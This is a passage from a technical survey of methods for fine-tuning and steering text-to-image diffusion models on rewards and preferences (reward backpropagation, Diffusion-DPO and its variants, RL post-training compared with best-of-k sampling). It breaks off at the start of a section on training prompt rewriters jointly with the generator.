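$$\nabla_\theta R=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial R}{\partial x_0}\,\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_1}\cdots\frac{\partial x_{t-2}}{\partial x_{t-1}}\;\frac{\partial f_\theta(x_t,c)}{\partial\theta}.$$

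The last factor describes how the weights affect the output of step $t$. The factors before it carry that effect through the remaining steps to the image and then to the score.

Backpropagating the reward through the sampling steps requires the network's intermediate values from every step, so memory grows in proportion to the number of steps. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal et al., 2023) gives figures for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Ordinary training on one image uses about 20 GB, so 50 sampling steps would use about 1 TB. Training a LoRA instead of all the weights reduces that to about 500 GB, and adding gradient checkpointing reduces it to 15 GB, which fits on one GPU. Checkpointing stores only some of the intermediate values and recomputes the others when the gradient reaches them, which roughly doubles the computation per update.

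The second difficulty is the size of the gradient. The term for the earliest of 50 steps contains 49 factors that link one array to the next. If each factor enlarged the gradient by 10%, together they would multiply it by about 107, and the early steps would far outweigh the rest. Clark, Vicol and colleagues measured growth of this kind in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), and *You Only Look One Step* (2025) also reports it.

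### How far back to go

The usual remedy for both problems is truncation, in which the generator runs all or most of its steps normally but the gradient passes through only some of them. Three methods from 2023 truncate the gradient in different ways.

| Method | Steps in the sampler | Steps the gradient passes through |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 40 | One, chosen at random from the last ten |
| DRaFT-K | 50 | The last K |
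| AlignProp | 50 | A random number, from none to all |

The first of these methods was ReFL, introduced in *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The paper's reward model, also called ImageReward, was trained on 137,000 comparisons and agreed with human choices about as often as two annotators agreed with each other (65% of the time). Xu, Liu and colleagues used it to score the generator's estimate of the clean image at every step. All the scores were low before step 15, but after step 30 they clearly separated good images from bad ones. ReFL therefore stops at a random late step, estimates the finished image from there and sends the gradient back through that step alone. To limit overfitting, it alternates these updates with ordinary training on captioned images.

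People preferred ReFL's images to those of the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 59% of comparisons on real users' prompts. In the same test, they preferred images from reward-weighted regression to the original's in only 40% of comparisons.

DRaFT, a method by Clark and colleagues, scores the finished image. Its full version sends the gradient back through all 50 sampling steps, but shorter versions learned faster and ended with higher scores. Using only the last step gave the best trade-off. Clark and colleagues improved this last-step version by adding fresh noise to copies of the finished image, removing it and averaging the gradients. With two noisy copies, training was about twice as efficient and needed about 10% more computation.

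Learning from the last step is enough, even though that step mostly settles fine detail, because the same LoRA is active at every step and an adjustment learned at the end also changes the early steps. Clark and colleagues switched the LoRA on for only part of the process and found from the resulting images that it had an effect throughout. In a similar test, Prabhudesai and colleagues found that the early steps mainly changed the content of the picture and the late ones its details.

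The three papers differ on how far back the gradient should go. Xu and colleagues found training through the last step alone very unstable, with bad results. For AlignProp, Prabhudesai and colleagues report an average reward of 2.91 with one step, 3.14 with ten and 3.30 with a random number of steps. Clark and colleagues, however, found one step better than ten, and slightly better than ReFL. Differences in training set-up could explain this, because a learning rate that suits a short chain may be too high for a long one with larger gradients. Clipping large gradients narrowed the gap between DRaFT's long and short versions but did not close it. The results agree more on the full chain, with which DRaFT did worse and the AlignProp model produced the same image for every prompt within two passes over the training data.

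### How much faster it is

On the same four GPUs, AlignProp reached a score of 2.8 on the HPSv2 reward in 48 minutes, while DDPO, the policy-gradient method of the previous section, took about 23 hours. Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT was more than 200 times faster than DDPO on the aesthetic score. They used a corrected run from DDPO's developers for the comparison because the DDPO paper's results came from a faulty implementation.

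When people compared pairs of images made from the same prompt, they also judged AlignProp's to be of better quality than DDPO's 82% of the time and more consistent with the text 64% of the time. Against the original Stable Diffusion, the figures were 79% and 66%. The larger gain in quality fits a reward learned from people's overall preferences. DRaFT sometimes improved the content of images as well. After a longer run on three rewards, its model nearly always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 did so less than half the time.

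These comparisons date from 2023 and used early versions of Stable Diffusion, so the speed-ups do not carry over to Flow-GRPO or DiffusionNFT, which learn much faster than DDPO. Reward gradients were faster because they calculate which changes help, while policy-gradient methods have to find them by trying random variations, and this is still true.

### From preferences to a loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the reward objective with the KL penalty. For any reward $R$, the distribution that maximises this objective is

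$$p^*(x|c)=\frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x|c)\,e^{R(x,c)/\beta},$$

where $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The best model thus keeps the original's probabilities and tilts them towards images with high rewards. Solving for the reward gives

$$R(x,c)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x|c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x|c)}+\beta\log Z(c).$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so $Z(c)$, which is the same for both images, cancels. With the trained model $p_\theta$ in place of $p^*$, the loss for a preferred image $x^w$ and a rejected image $x^l$ is

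$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w|c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w|c)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l|c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l|c)}\right).$$

Unlike a language model, a diffusion model cannot compute these probabilities directly. Bram Wallace and colleagues developed Diffusion-DPO, which works around this in four steps. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (Kim, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) sets out these steps line by line.

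1. It compares whole denoising paths instead of finished images, since step probabilities are easy to compute.
2. The loss now needs an average over the paths that could have led to each image, and nobody can sample those efficiently. Diffusion-DPO substitutes the noising process: it adds noise to the finished image and treats the result as a point on such a path.
3. The logarithm of a path's probability is a sum over steps, and this sum sits inside $-\log\sigma$. That function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the average of the loss over single steps is at least as large as the loss of the average. Training can therefore pick one random step at a time and lower an upper bound.
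4. Each step compares Gaussian distributions, and the comparison reduces to squared errors in predicting the noise.

Let $e_\theta$ be the trained model's squared error on a noisy copy of an image and $e_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the original model's error on the same copy. The difference $s=e_{\mathrm{ref}}-e_\theta$ measures how much better the trained model denoises that image. Up to constant factors it stands in for the log-ratio in the DPO loss, and the result is

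$$L=-\log\sigma\big(B\,(s^w-s^l)\big),$$

averaged over pairs, noise levels and noise samples. The constant $B$ combines $\beta$ with the number of steps. Only the third move gives a true bound. The second is an approximation, so a lower value of $L$ does not guarantee a lower value of the exact DPO loss.

The loss also works for flow-matching models, with velocity in place of noise. *ColorFLUX* (2026) uses this form to train a model that restores colour to old photographs.

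### One pair in numbers

Suppose a person preferred the picture with the red bench and blue umbrella to one with the colours swapped. We take one number from the noisy copy of each picture and set $B=50$.

| | Preferred image | Rejected image |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| Original model's prediction | 0.80 | −0.40 |
| Original model's squared error | 0.0400 | 0.0100 |
| Prediction after some training | 0.85 | −0.35 |
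| Squared error after some training | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| Improvement $s$ | +0.0175 | −0.0125 |

Before training, the two models are identical, so both improvements are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5=0.69$. After training, the difference between the improvements is 0.03, which gives $\sigma(1.5)=0.82$ and a loss of 0.20. The prediction for the preferred image has moved towards the true noise, and the prediction for the rejected image has moved away from it. The model is now more likely to generate images like the preferred one and less likely to generate images like the rejected one. The gradient also shrinks as the model learns the pair, because it is proportional to $1-\sigma$, which has fallen from 0.50 to 0.18.

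The loss depends only on the difference between the two improvements, so improvements of −0.01 and −0.04 would give the same loss of 0.20, even though the model would now denoise both pictures worse than before. The loss can also keep falling as the difference grows, so a single pair provides no stopping point for training.

### What Diffusion-DPO achieved, and two variants

Diffusion-DPO trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL on 851,000 human-labelled pairs from the second version of Pick-a-Pic. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (Wang, Ermon and colleagues, 2026) tested the released models. On varied prompts, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.17 to 0.35 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.78 to 1.07 for SDXL. GenEval scores barely changed, rising from 0.42 to 0.43 and from 0.55 to 0.57 respectively. Picking the prettier of two pictures gives the model little information about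 where objects should go. Kim and colleagues note that no public set of human preferences specifically covers how well images match their prompts.

D3PO, another early method, applies the DPO comparison to the denoising steps the generator took. The generator draws two images for a prompt, the system records both denoising paths, and a person chooses one image. Training then treats every step on the chosen path as better than the corresponding step on the other. This makes the second move above unnecessary, but it requires new images and new judgements, since collections such as Pick-a-Pic contain only finished images.

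Diffusion-KTO does not need preference pairs. Each image has one label, liked or disliked, and training raises $s$ for liked images and lowers it for disliked ones, relative to a common reference level. An app can collect such labels with a thumbs-up button. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, the HPSv2 score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 rose from 26.95 to 27.25 with Diffusion-DPO and to 27.89 with Diffusion-KTO. Both methods used Pick-a-Pic data, so training without the pairing did not hurt results on this measure.

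### Lists instead of pairs

Many Pick-a-Pic prompts have more than two images. Splitting these images into pairs hides how good each one is compared with the whole group. Training on the pairs then makes the generator less likely to produce an image that lost one comparison, even if that image is better than most of the others.

Wang and colleagues' method, LAIR, trains on the whole list. PickScore first scores all the images for a prompt. A softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and LAIR subtracts the average share $1/N$ from each. If three images have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their weights $w_i$ are +0.27, −0.03 and −0.23. The middle image is hardly affected, whereas in a pair with the best image it would have been the loser. LAIR then lowers

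$$-\sum_i w_i s_i+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_i s_i^2 ,\qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad s_i=\frac{N\,w_i}{2\lambda}.$$

Every image now has a finite target, and training does not reward the model for exceeding it. The table gives GenEval scores and average ImageReward scores from Wang and colleagues.

| Training | GenEval, SD 1.5 | GenEval, SDXL | ImageReward, SD 1.5 | ImageReward, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
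| None | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 1.07 |
| LAIR | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 1.10 |

The gain is large for the older model and small for SDXL, whose counting score fell from 0.43 to 0.40. The comparison also changes two things at once, because LAIR replaces pairs with lists and people's choices with PickScore's ratings.

A further experiment suggests that the lists matter less to LAIR than its name implies. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, full LAIR raised PickScore from 21.24 to 21.99. A version given only the identity of the best image in each list reached 21.94, more than 90% of the gain. A version given the complete ranking but not the distances between scores reached only 21.73, probably because equal spacing between ranks exaggerates small differences among mediocre images.

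### Contrast at each step

Diffusion-DPO's targets come from noise added to finished images during training, but the generator may take a different path to such an image. Kim and colleagues' method, DDSPO, keeps the form of the loss but takes the targets from the predictions of two other models, one to imitate and one to avoid. These models can be copies of the generator, one trained on preferred images and the other on rejected ones.

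A second version needs no human labels. It trains the model to imitate the original generator's prediction for the full prompt and to avoid that generator's prediction when 40 to 70% of the prompt's words are removed. The model thus learns to avoid the images it would produce if part of the prompt were missing.

The researchers used this deletion method to make training pairs for 200,000 prompts, and used the pairs for both Diffusion-DPO and DDSPO. Stable Diffusion 1.4's GenEval score rose from 0.42 to 0.48 with Diffusion-DPO and to 0.50 with DDSPO. About three quarters of DDSPO's improvement therefore came from the pairs, which target prompt-following, and one quarter from the new step-level targets. Both methods made the images less similar to real photographs by a standard statistical measure, though the effect was somewhat smaller with DDSPO. On the stronger Stable Diffusion 3 Medium,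 DDSPO raised the GenEval score from 0.71 to 0.74.

DDSPO only partly follows the generator's denoising path. Its targets are real denoising predictions, but it still makes them on inputs created by adding noise to finished images.

### Real images as the preferred side

A preference label records which of two images is better, but both may be poor. In *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) give examples of preferred images from Pick-a-Pic that have visible defects and unnatural colours. Training on such pairs can hold back a generator that already produces better images than the models that made the pairs. When they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on Pick-a-Pic's 851,000 pairs with Diffusion-DPO, its PickScore rose from 22.42 to 22.70, but its technical quality, measured by DeQA, fell from 4.09 to 3.96.

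Their alternative uses professional photographs as the preferred images. A detector finds the most prominent region of each photograph, and an old inpainting model redraws that region, usually badly. The photograph and its damaged copy form a preference pair without needing an annotator. Training first teaches the generator to favour real photographs over its own pictures, then applies Diffusion-DPO to the pairs. Without the first step, the gains were much smaller, probably because photographs are too unlike the generator's initial output.

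The results below are for Stable Diffusion 1.5. HPSv3 is a newer model of human preference.

| Training data | PickScore | HPSv3 | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.65 | 5.98 | 3.70 |
| 851,000 human-labelled pairs | 21.03 | 6.80 | 3.78 |
| 512 photographs and damaged copies | 21.04 | 7.33 | 3.96 |
| Popular AI images and damaged copies | 21.57 | 8.67 | 4.01 |

Using 512 pairs worked as well as using 851,000, and adding more helped little. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the photographs raised PickScore to 22.80 and DeQA to 4.26, without the loss of quality that the human-labelled pairs had caused. In a study with 18 participants and 60 prompts, participants also preferred the resulting images to the baselines'. Some caution is warranted about the HPSv3 scores because the photographs come from the dataset published with that model.

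The last row of the table weakens the argument for using real images in particular. The images in that row came from Civitai, a site where people share AI-generated images, and training on them produced higher scores than training on the photographs on all three measures. People had already selected the images in both collections for quality, so human judgement still guides the training, through the choice of good examples instead of labels on pairs. None of the three measures checks objects, counts and positions as GenEval does, so the evidence for this kind of data is mainly about appearance.

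### What each route requires

Reward gradients require a reward that is differentiable with respect to the image. PickScore and ImageReward qualify because they are neural networks with public weights. GenEval's yes-or-no verdict does not, and neither does a rating from a commercial model that returns only text. Developers can sometimes build a differentiable substitute. Clark and colleagues wrote a differentiable version of JPEG compression to train a generator to make images with small file sizes, and used an object detector's confidence scores to remove people from pictures of a farmers' market. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* also mentions surrogates, which are differentiable models trained to imitate a reward that has no gradient. The generator has to produce new images throughout training, and the gradient must pass through the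 image decoder as well as the denoising steps.

Preference training requires a fixed set of comparisons, or of labelled or scored images, and usually a frozen copy of the original generator. Except in methods such as D3PO, it generates no images during training, which keeps compute low. LAIR, for example, took about 24 GPU hours for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 140 for SDXL. The comparisons can come from people or from any scorer that can rank two images, so GenEval's results could be used to label pairs even though they have no gradient. But a fixed set covers only the mistakes in its own images, so if the generator starts making new mistakes during training, it can't learn to avoid them until someone collects new comparisons.

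## What weight updates add that rewording and resampling do not

A fine-tuned generator may score higher because it can draw pictures that the original could not, or because it more often draws the good pictures that the original produced only occasionally. In the second case, a user could get much of the benefit without training by running the original several times and keeping the best picture. This method, called best-of-k selection, is the obvious baseline for any weight update.

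Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, made this comparison using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and the public Flow-GRPO model trained on the GenEval reward. Both models generated 32 images for each of GenEval's 553 prompts, using the same 32 samples of starting noise. Flow-GRPO had not trained on any of these prompts. An image counted as correct only if it showed exactly the requested number of each object. GenEval's own rule mostly allows extra objects, so the scores are lower than usual, at 0.51 before training and 0.91 after, instead of 0.64 and 0.94.

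The results take the form of pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ images for a prompt is correct. If $m$ of $n$ images are correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is the share of all possible sets of $k$ images that contain a correct one. With one correct image out of four, pass@2 is 0.5, because three of the six possible pairs include it. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate per image, and with 32 images, pass@32 is the share of prompts that the model solved at least once.

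### Sharpening and unlocking

Let $k^*$ be the smallest number of images at which the original model's pass@k reaches the trained model's pass@1. Zhang and Liu call a skill *sharpened* if $k^*$ is at most 32 and training raises pass@32 by at most 0.02. They call it *unlocked* if the original model does not reach that level within 32 images, and *mixed* otherwise.

| Skill | Pass@1, original | Pass@1, trained | $k^*$ | Pass@32, original | Pass@32, trained |
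|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.84 | 0.98 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 0.50 | 0.95 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.94 | 8 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Colours | 0.71 | 0.89 | 5 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Position | 0.16 | 0.94 | over 32 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Two coloured objects | 0.37 | 0.79 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| All prompts | 0.51 | 0.91 | 31 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

On the first four skills, one image from the trained model is equivalent to 4 to 10 from the original. But the original had already solved 347 of the 353 prompts for these skills at least once, so training could add almost no newly solved prompts. The whole-benchmark figure of 31 is an average that does not match any of the six skills.

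Position is different. If every position prompt had a 16% chance of success per image, 32 independent attempts would solve

$$1-(1-0.16)^{32}\approx 0.996$$

of them. The measured value is 0.69. The failures must therefore be concentrated in particular prompts: the original never solved 31 of the 100, and on the other 69 it succeeded about 23% of the time. Drawing more images helps with the second group and does very little for the first.

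The trained model solves those 31 prompts 93% of the time. The prompts are ordinary requests, such as "a cup left of an umbrella". For "a dog right of a tie", the original model usually draws a dog wearing a tie. The detector found both objects in 30 of the original model's 32 images for that prompt, but found the requested arrangement in none.

Zhang and Liu then drew 128 images per position prompt from the original model. Its pass@128 was 0.89, below the 0.94 that the trained model reaches with a single image. Twenty of the 31 previously unsolved prompts produced at least one success, so "unlocked" partly means that very rare successes became routine. The other 11 failed all 128 times, which is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2% for each.

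Comparing prompts by how often the original model solved them gives better evidence that training does more than resampling. Position prompts with no successes in 32 images ended at 93% after training, and those with 9 to 16 successes ended at 95%. On the other five skills, the same two groups ended at 31% and 93%. If training had only made existing successes more frequent, the position prompts should have finished in roughly the order they started in, as the prompts for the other skills did.

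Prompts for two coloured objects show some of both effects. The original model catches up at eight images, but training also raises pass@32 from 0.90 to 0.98. Nine of the ten previously unsolved prompts gained at least one success, though the average success rate across the ten was only 24%. Under GenEval's looser rule, pass@32 rises by only 0.02 and the skill counts as sharpened, so the classification depends on how the scorer treats extra objects.

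The results for text rendering are also mixed. Zhang and Liu tested it with a separate Flow-GRPO model on 200 prompts. Training raised the share of images with the exact wording from 0.19 to 0.64, but the original model has the same chance of getting the wording right at least once in 12 images. Pass@32, the share of prompts with at least one correct image in 32, rose from 0.79 to 0.97, and the trained model rendered 37 of the 42 strings that the original had never got right. Pass@32 rose by 0.11 for strings of up to 13 characters and by 0.26 for those of 17 or more.

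Using the GenEval detector to choose the best of eight original images recovers 90% of the training gain on the five skills other than position, but 41% on position.

### How one training run could do both

GRPO learns from differences within a group of images made for the same prompt. If the original model succeeds on a prompt 1% of the time, a group of 24 images has a 79% chance of containing no successes. GenEval's reward gives partial credit for drawing both objects, but its credit for the arrangement is all or nothing, so the model can learn from such a group to draw a dog and a tie, but not where to put them. The model also cannot explore more widely on prompts where it keeps failing, because Flow-GRPO fixes the amount of noise in each step.

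Zhang and Liu's explanation is that the model uses the same weights for different prompts. Training on a success for one "left of" prompt changes weights that other "left of" prompts also use, so the model can improve on those prompts without having succeeded on them. This should work when many prompts fail for the same reason, some of them occasionally succeed, and the training data contains enough of them. Position prompts meet all three conditions and make up 41% of Flow-GRPO's training prompts. The explanation fits the results, but Zhang and Liu did not measure whether the gradients for different prompts point in the same direction.

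A separate calculation supports the idea that something beyond reweighting took place. The ideal solution of the reward objective with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every correct image by the same factor. If the reward is 1 for a correct image and 0 otherwise, and a prompt's success rate is $q$ before training and $p$ after, then

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{q}{1-q} .$$

The odds of success should thus rise by the same factor for all prompts. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, tested this on the same pair of models with 398 new prompts and found an average factor of about six, which would raise a 5% success rate to 24%. But in Zhang and Liu's data, the success rate rose to 91% on position prompts that the original model had solved once or twice in 32 attempts. Sampling noise could not explain 69% of the variation in the factor across Bhatnagar's prompts,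 and the gain was larger on prompts where the original model was weaker. Real training never reaches the ideal solution and applies the penalty at each denoising step, so the formula is only a point of comparison.

Some failures persist because they come from how the original model interprets a particular word. For the prompt "a purple bear", Stable Diffusion draws a purple toy, which the detector classifies as a teddy bear, and Flow-GRPO's model does the same. The version trained without a KL penalty draws an animal and passes every time. It also draws "a brown orange" as a dried slice, which passes the detector in 97% of images.

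The run without the penalty gave every picture the same pale background. Ten prompts fell more than 0.1 below their original scores, compared with one in the run with the penalty. "A white sandwich" dropped from 0.28 to 0.03 without the penalty but rose to 0.84 with it. The two trained models have almost identical average scores, 0.91 and 0.92, so the averages do not show these differences.

Images for the same prompt also became more alike in the penalised model. Zhang and Liu found that the average distance between image features among eight samples fell from 0.36 to 0.24. Part of that drop could be harmless, since incorrect images vary in many ways and there were now fewer of them. But the distance also fell among correct images alone, from 0.34 to 0.24. The model tends to draw unlocked positions in one stock layout, with the two objects side by side on a plain background. Other researchers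 have proposed rewarding variety to counter this.

### Positions with unfamiliar objects

The public models show only the end of training, so Zhang and Liu trained small adapters to see the order in which the effects appear. They trained on 60 of GenEval's 80 object classes and kept the other 20 for testing. A first run covered all skills and stopped after 14,000 images. It raised the success rate on unseen GenEval prompts from 0.51 to 0.56. Generating two images per prompt with the original model would match that gain. On prompts that the original had never solved, the success rate was only 2%.

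A second run trained on nothing but positions. In the table, "unsolved" prompts are those with no success in the original's 32 images.

| Training images | Familiar objects, all prompts | Familiar objects, unsolved prompts | Held-out objects, all prompts | Held-out objects, unsolved prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 26,000 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 44,000 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
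| 78,000 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 95,000 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.13 |

Early in training, both groups improved equally and only by sharpening. Unlocking came later, mainly for objects that the model had practised placing, and one unfamiliar object in a prompt was enough to hinder it. Whether a familiar-object prompt was in the training data made no measurable difference. The model seems to learn positions object by object, and a rising reward early in training does not show that it has begun to learn them.

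This was one run on one GPU, with only 13 unsolved prompts in the familiar group and 17 in the held-out group. The gap may close with longer training.

### Human judges and realistic selection

Zhang and Liu's study used one base model, one algorithm and one detector. The detector provided the training reward, chose the image in best-of-k and judged the final results, and nobody checked its judgments by looking at the images. Bhatnagar's study fills several of these gaps. Three people who had no part in designing it made 6,371 labels without knowing which model had generated each image, and the automatic choosers were separate from the judges.

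On the 79 prompts that asked for a position, a person who looked through eight images from the original model found a correct one 52% of the time, while a single image from the trained model was correct 92% of the time. On the other 319 prompts, looking through three images from the original model worked as well as taking one from the trained model. One person judged each series of original images in sequence, which may have helped the original model a little, but the gap on position prompts is much too large for that to matter.

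Most users will not want to look through the images themselves, so Bhatnagar had an eight-billion-parameter vision-language model choose among 16 images by asking it whether each one showed the prompt. In two rounds of human judging, its choice was 5.5 and 6.5 points less accurate than a single image from the trained model. The whole deficit came from position prompts, where the trained model led by 37 and 39 points; on other prompts the two were about equal. According to the automatic judges, the 16 images included a correct one for 76% of all prompts, but the chooser picked a correct one for only 59%. On prompts that don't involve position, best-of-k is therefore limited mostly by the chooser. It also uses about 16 times as much computation per request.

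The overall result depends on the judge. A detector similar to GenEval's passed 90% of the trained model's correct images but only 79% of the correct images chosen from the original model's output, so it reported a gap of 10.8 points where people found 5.5. A vision-language judge found no gap, because it accepted 35% of the wrong images that the vision-language chooser had picked but only 19% of the trained model's wrong images. Zhang and Liu's detector is the training reward, so it probably favours the trained model too, which makes the exact values of $k^*$ somewhat doubtful. The position result holds when people judge the images.

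With up to 128 images for each of the 398 prompts, the trained model solved 20 prompts that the original did not, and the original solved 3 that the trained model did not. Bhatnagar then gave the original 1,024 attempts at each of the 20, and it solved 10. Eight of the remaining 10 combined a position with unusual colours, as in "a green laptop left of a pink pizza".

Training did worse than best-of-16 selection on some prompts. For prompts that ask for given numbers of two kinds of object, such as three books and four bottles, people accepted 18% of the trained model's images and 37% of the best-of-16 choices. This may be because Flow-GRPO's training prompts each specify a number for only one kind of object.

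The pattern also appears in other models. Best-of-16 sampling from the original FLUX.1-dev scored 29 points below the Flow-GRPO adapter on position prompts and 3 points below it on the rest, though only automatic judges scored these images. One sample from the DiffusionNFT version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium matched the best of about five images from the original model when the chooser was perfect, close to the 7.5 for Flow-GRPO. The DiffusionNFT figure is an average over all prompt types, so it doesn't show whether the method produces the same large gain on position prompts.

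### Whether a better prompt could do the same

Both studies resample a fixed prompt. Neither tests whether different wording would get the original model to put the dog beside the tie, and no published experiment appears to have tried rewording the prompts that the original model never gets right.

The closest evidence comes from RePrompt, a prompt rewriter that Wu and colleagues trained with FLUX.1-dev. With Stable Diffusion 3 frozen, RePrompt raised the GenEval position score from 0.22 to 0.59, and GPT-4 with no special training raised it to 0.48. Rewording can therefore fix a good part of the difficulty with positions, so a failure that resampling cannot fix does not necessarily need a weight update.

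These scores are averages per image, though, and do not show which prompts improved. Under GenEval's own rule, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium solves 76% of position prompts at least once in 32 images. If Stable Diffusion 3 is similar, a rewriter could reach 0.59 by solving those prompts more often while the never-solved ones stayed at zero. It is just as possible that the rewriter improves the never-solved prompts. When the original model draws both objects in one of these prompts, it arranges them correctly 5% of the time, and wording that makes the layout seem natural might produce the correct layout far more often.

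A fairly small experiment could decide between these possibilities. It would put a rewriter in front of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, generate 32 images for each of the 31 prompts, and score them against the original request. A search over many wordings should count as an improvement only if it beats the same number of images from the unchanged prompt.

Until someone does this, GenEval scores for rewriters and weight updates are hard to compare, because the two methods are often applied to different generators. SCOPE's rewriter and Flow-GRPO both reached 0.95, but SCOPE started from 0.87 with Qwen-Image and Flow-GRPO from 0.63 with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The results of weight updates can also depend on how prompts are worded. Bhatnagar cites a finding that Flow-GRPO's GenEval model loses accuracy when its prompts are reworded.

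### Steering the picture while it forms

Another option is to intervene in the denoising steps, leaving both the prompt and the generator's weights unchanged. This might help with positions, since the layout forms early. On 33 prompts where training had helped a great deal, Bhatnagar used the trained model for the first 8 of 40 steps and the original model for the remaining 32. This kept 89% of the gain from training, while the reverse order kept 30%.

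Reward guidance is the most direct form of steering. At each step, the sampler needs the direction in which the noisy array $x_t$ becomes more probable, called the score, which the network's noise prediction supplies up to a factor. Taking the gradient of the logarithm of the ideal penalised solution gives

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p^*(x_t|c)=\nabla_{x_t}\log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t|c)+\gamma\,\nabla_{x_t}r_t(x_t,c),$$

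where $r_t$ is the reward to expect from the unfinished picture and $\gamma$ sets the strength. The first term is the original generator's own prediction, and the second pushes the array towards a higher reward. Classifier guidance, an older method, has the same form, with the log-probability that a classifier assigns to the description in place of the reward.

$r_t$ is hard to estimate because reward models learn from finished images. Methods that use the gradient first estimate the clean image and then score that estimate. According to *Diffusion Blend* (Cheng, Doudi and colleagues, 2025), the resulting signal is noisy and takes a lot of computation. Other methods avoid the gradient by carrying several unfinished images forward and continuing with the promising ones, which requires much more sampling.

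Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Gradient Guidance for Test-Time Multi-Preference Alignment of Diffusion Models*, avoid scoring unfinished pictures altogether. They take the steering direction from the difference between two existing generators, one with a wanted trait and one with an unwanted trait:

$$s=s_{\text{anchor}}+\sum_i\gamma_i\,(s_{i,\text{wanted}}-s_{i,\text{unwanted}}).$$

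Each $s$ is one model's score for the same noisy array. In one example, a model fine-tuned for safety had drifted towards an anime style, so Lu and colleagues added its prediction and subtracted that of an anime model. With five such pairs at once, the method improved on the base model in all five measures, which included PickScore, safety and photographic realism. FK Steering, which carries several pictures forward, improved three of the five. Specialised fine-tuned models still scored higher on four of the five measures, usually while doing worse on others. Lu and colleagues point out that their rule is approximate, because adding noise to several distributions and then combining them gives a different result from combining them and then adding noise. The samples therefore may not follow the intended distribution.

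Cheng and colleagues use a related formula to let the user choose how far to depart from the original. If $f_{\text{pre}}$ is the original's denoising update and $f_{\text{ft}}$ the fine-tuned model's, the sampler uses

$$f_\lambda=f_{\text{pre}}+\lambda\,(f_{\text{ft}}-f_{\text{pre}}).$$

Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the original model, $\lambda=1$ gives the fine-tuned model, and $\lambda=2$ approximates training with half the KL penalty. The images resembled those from models retrained for each setting. Zhang and Liu similarly scaled the adapter's weights. At half strength, Flow-GRPO's adapter already raised pass@16 on positions from 0.60 to 0.96, while the success rate per image was still 0.59.

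Steering of this kind changes no weights at generation time, but it depends on models that someone has already fine-tuned. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, instead train a small separate controller to prevent sexual and violent images. Every few steps it reads summary statistics of the noisy array and an estimate of how unsafe the picture is becoming. It then chooses a number $a_t$ between 0 and 1, and the sampler subtracts that much of the unsafe component $d_t$ from the noise prediction:

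$$\tilde\epsilon_t=\epsilon_t-\kappa\,a_t\,d_t .$$

The constant $\kappa$ limits the correction. The controller learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward for lowering the unsafe estimate, a penalty for intervening, and a final score for the image's appearance and fidelity to the prompt. The method doesn't change the prompt, its encoding or the generator, so it does not belong under the textual, visual or multimodal targets, and neither does best-of-k selection.

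These steering experiments mostly measured preference, style and safety, so they provide little evidence about object positions. Bhatnagar tested position prompts with a search in which each new round of images starts from noise similar to that of the best image so far. With 16 images per prompt, the search got 48% of the prompts right, compared with 40% for plain best-of-16 and 78% for a single image from the trained model.

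## Training the prompt rewriter and the generator together

The simplest way to combine prompt and weight optimisation is to put a prompt rewriter in front of a separately tuned generator. This needs no new algorithm, but separate training does not maximise the reward of the whole system, $J(\phi,\theta)$, which depends on both parts. The rewriter learns the best wording for the original weights $\theta_0$, not the tuned weights it is paired with. The generator learns the best weights for prompts in users' own words, but in the combined system it receives rewritten prompts unlike those it was trained on.

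### How released systems combine the two

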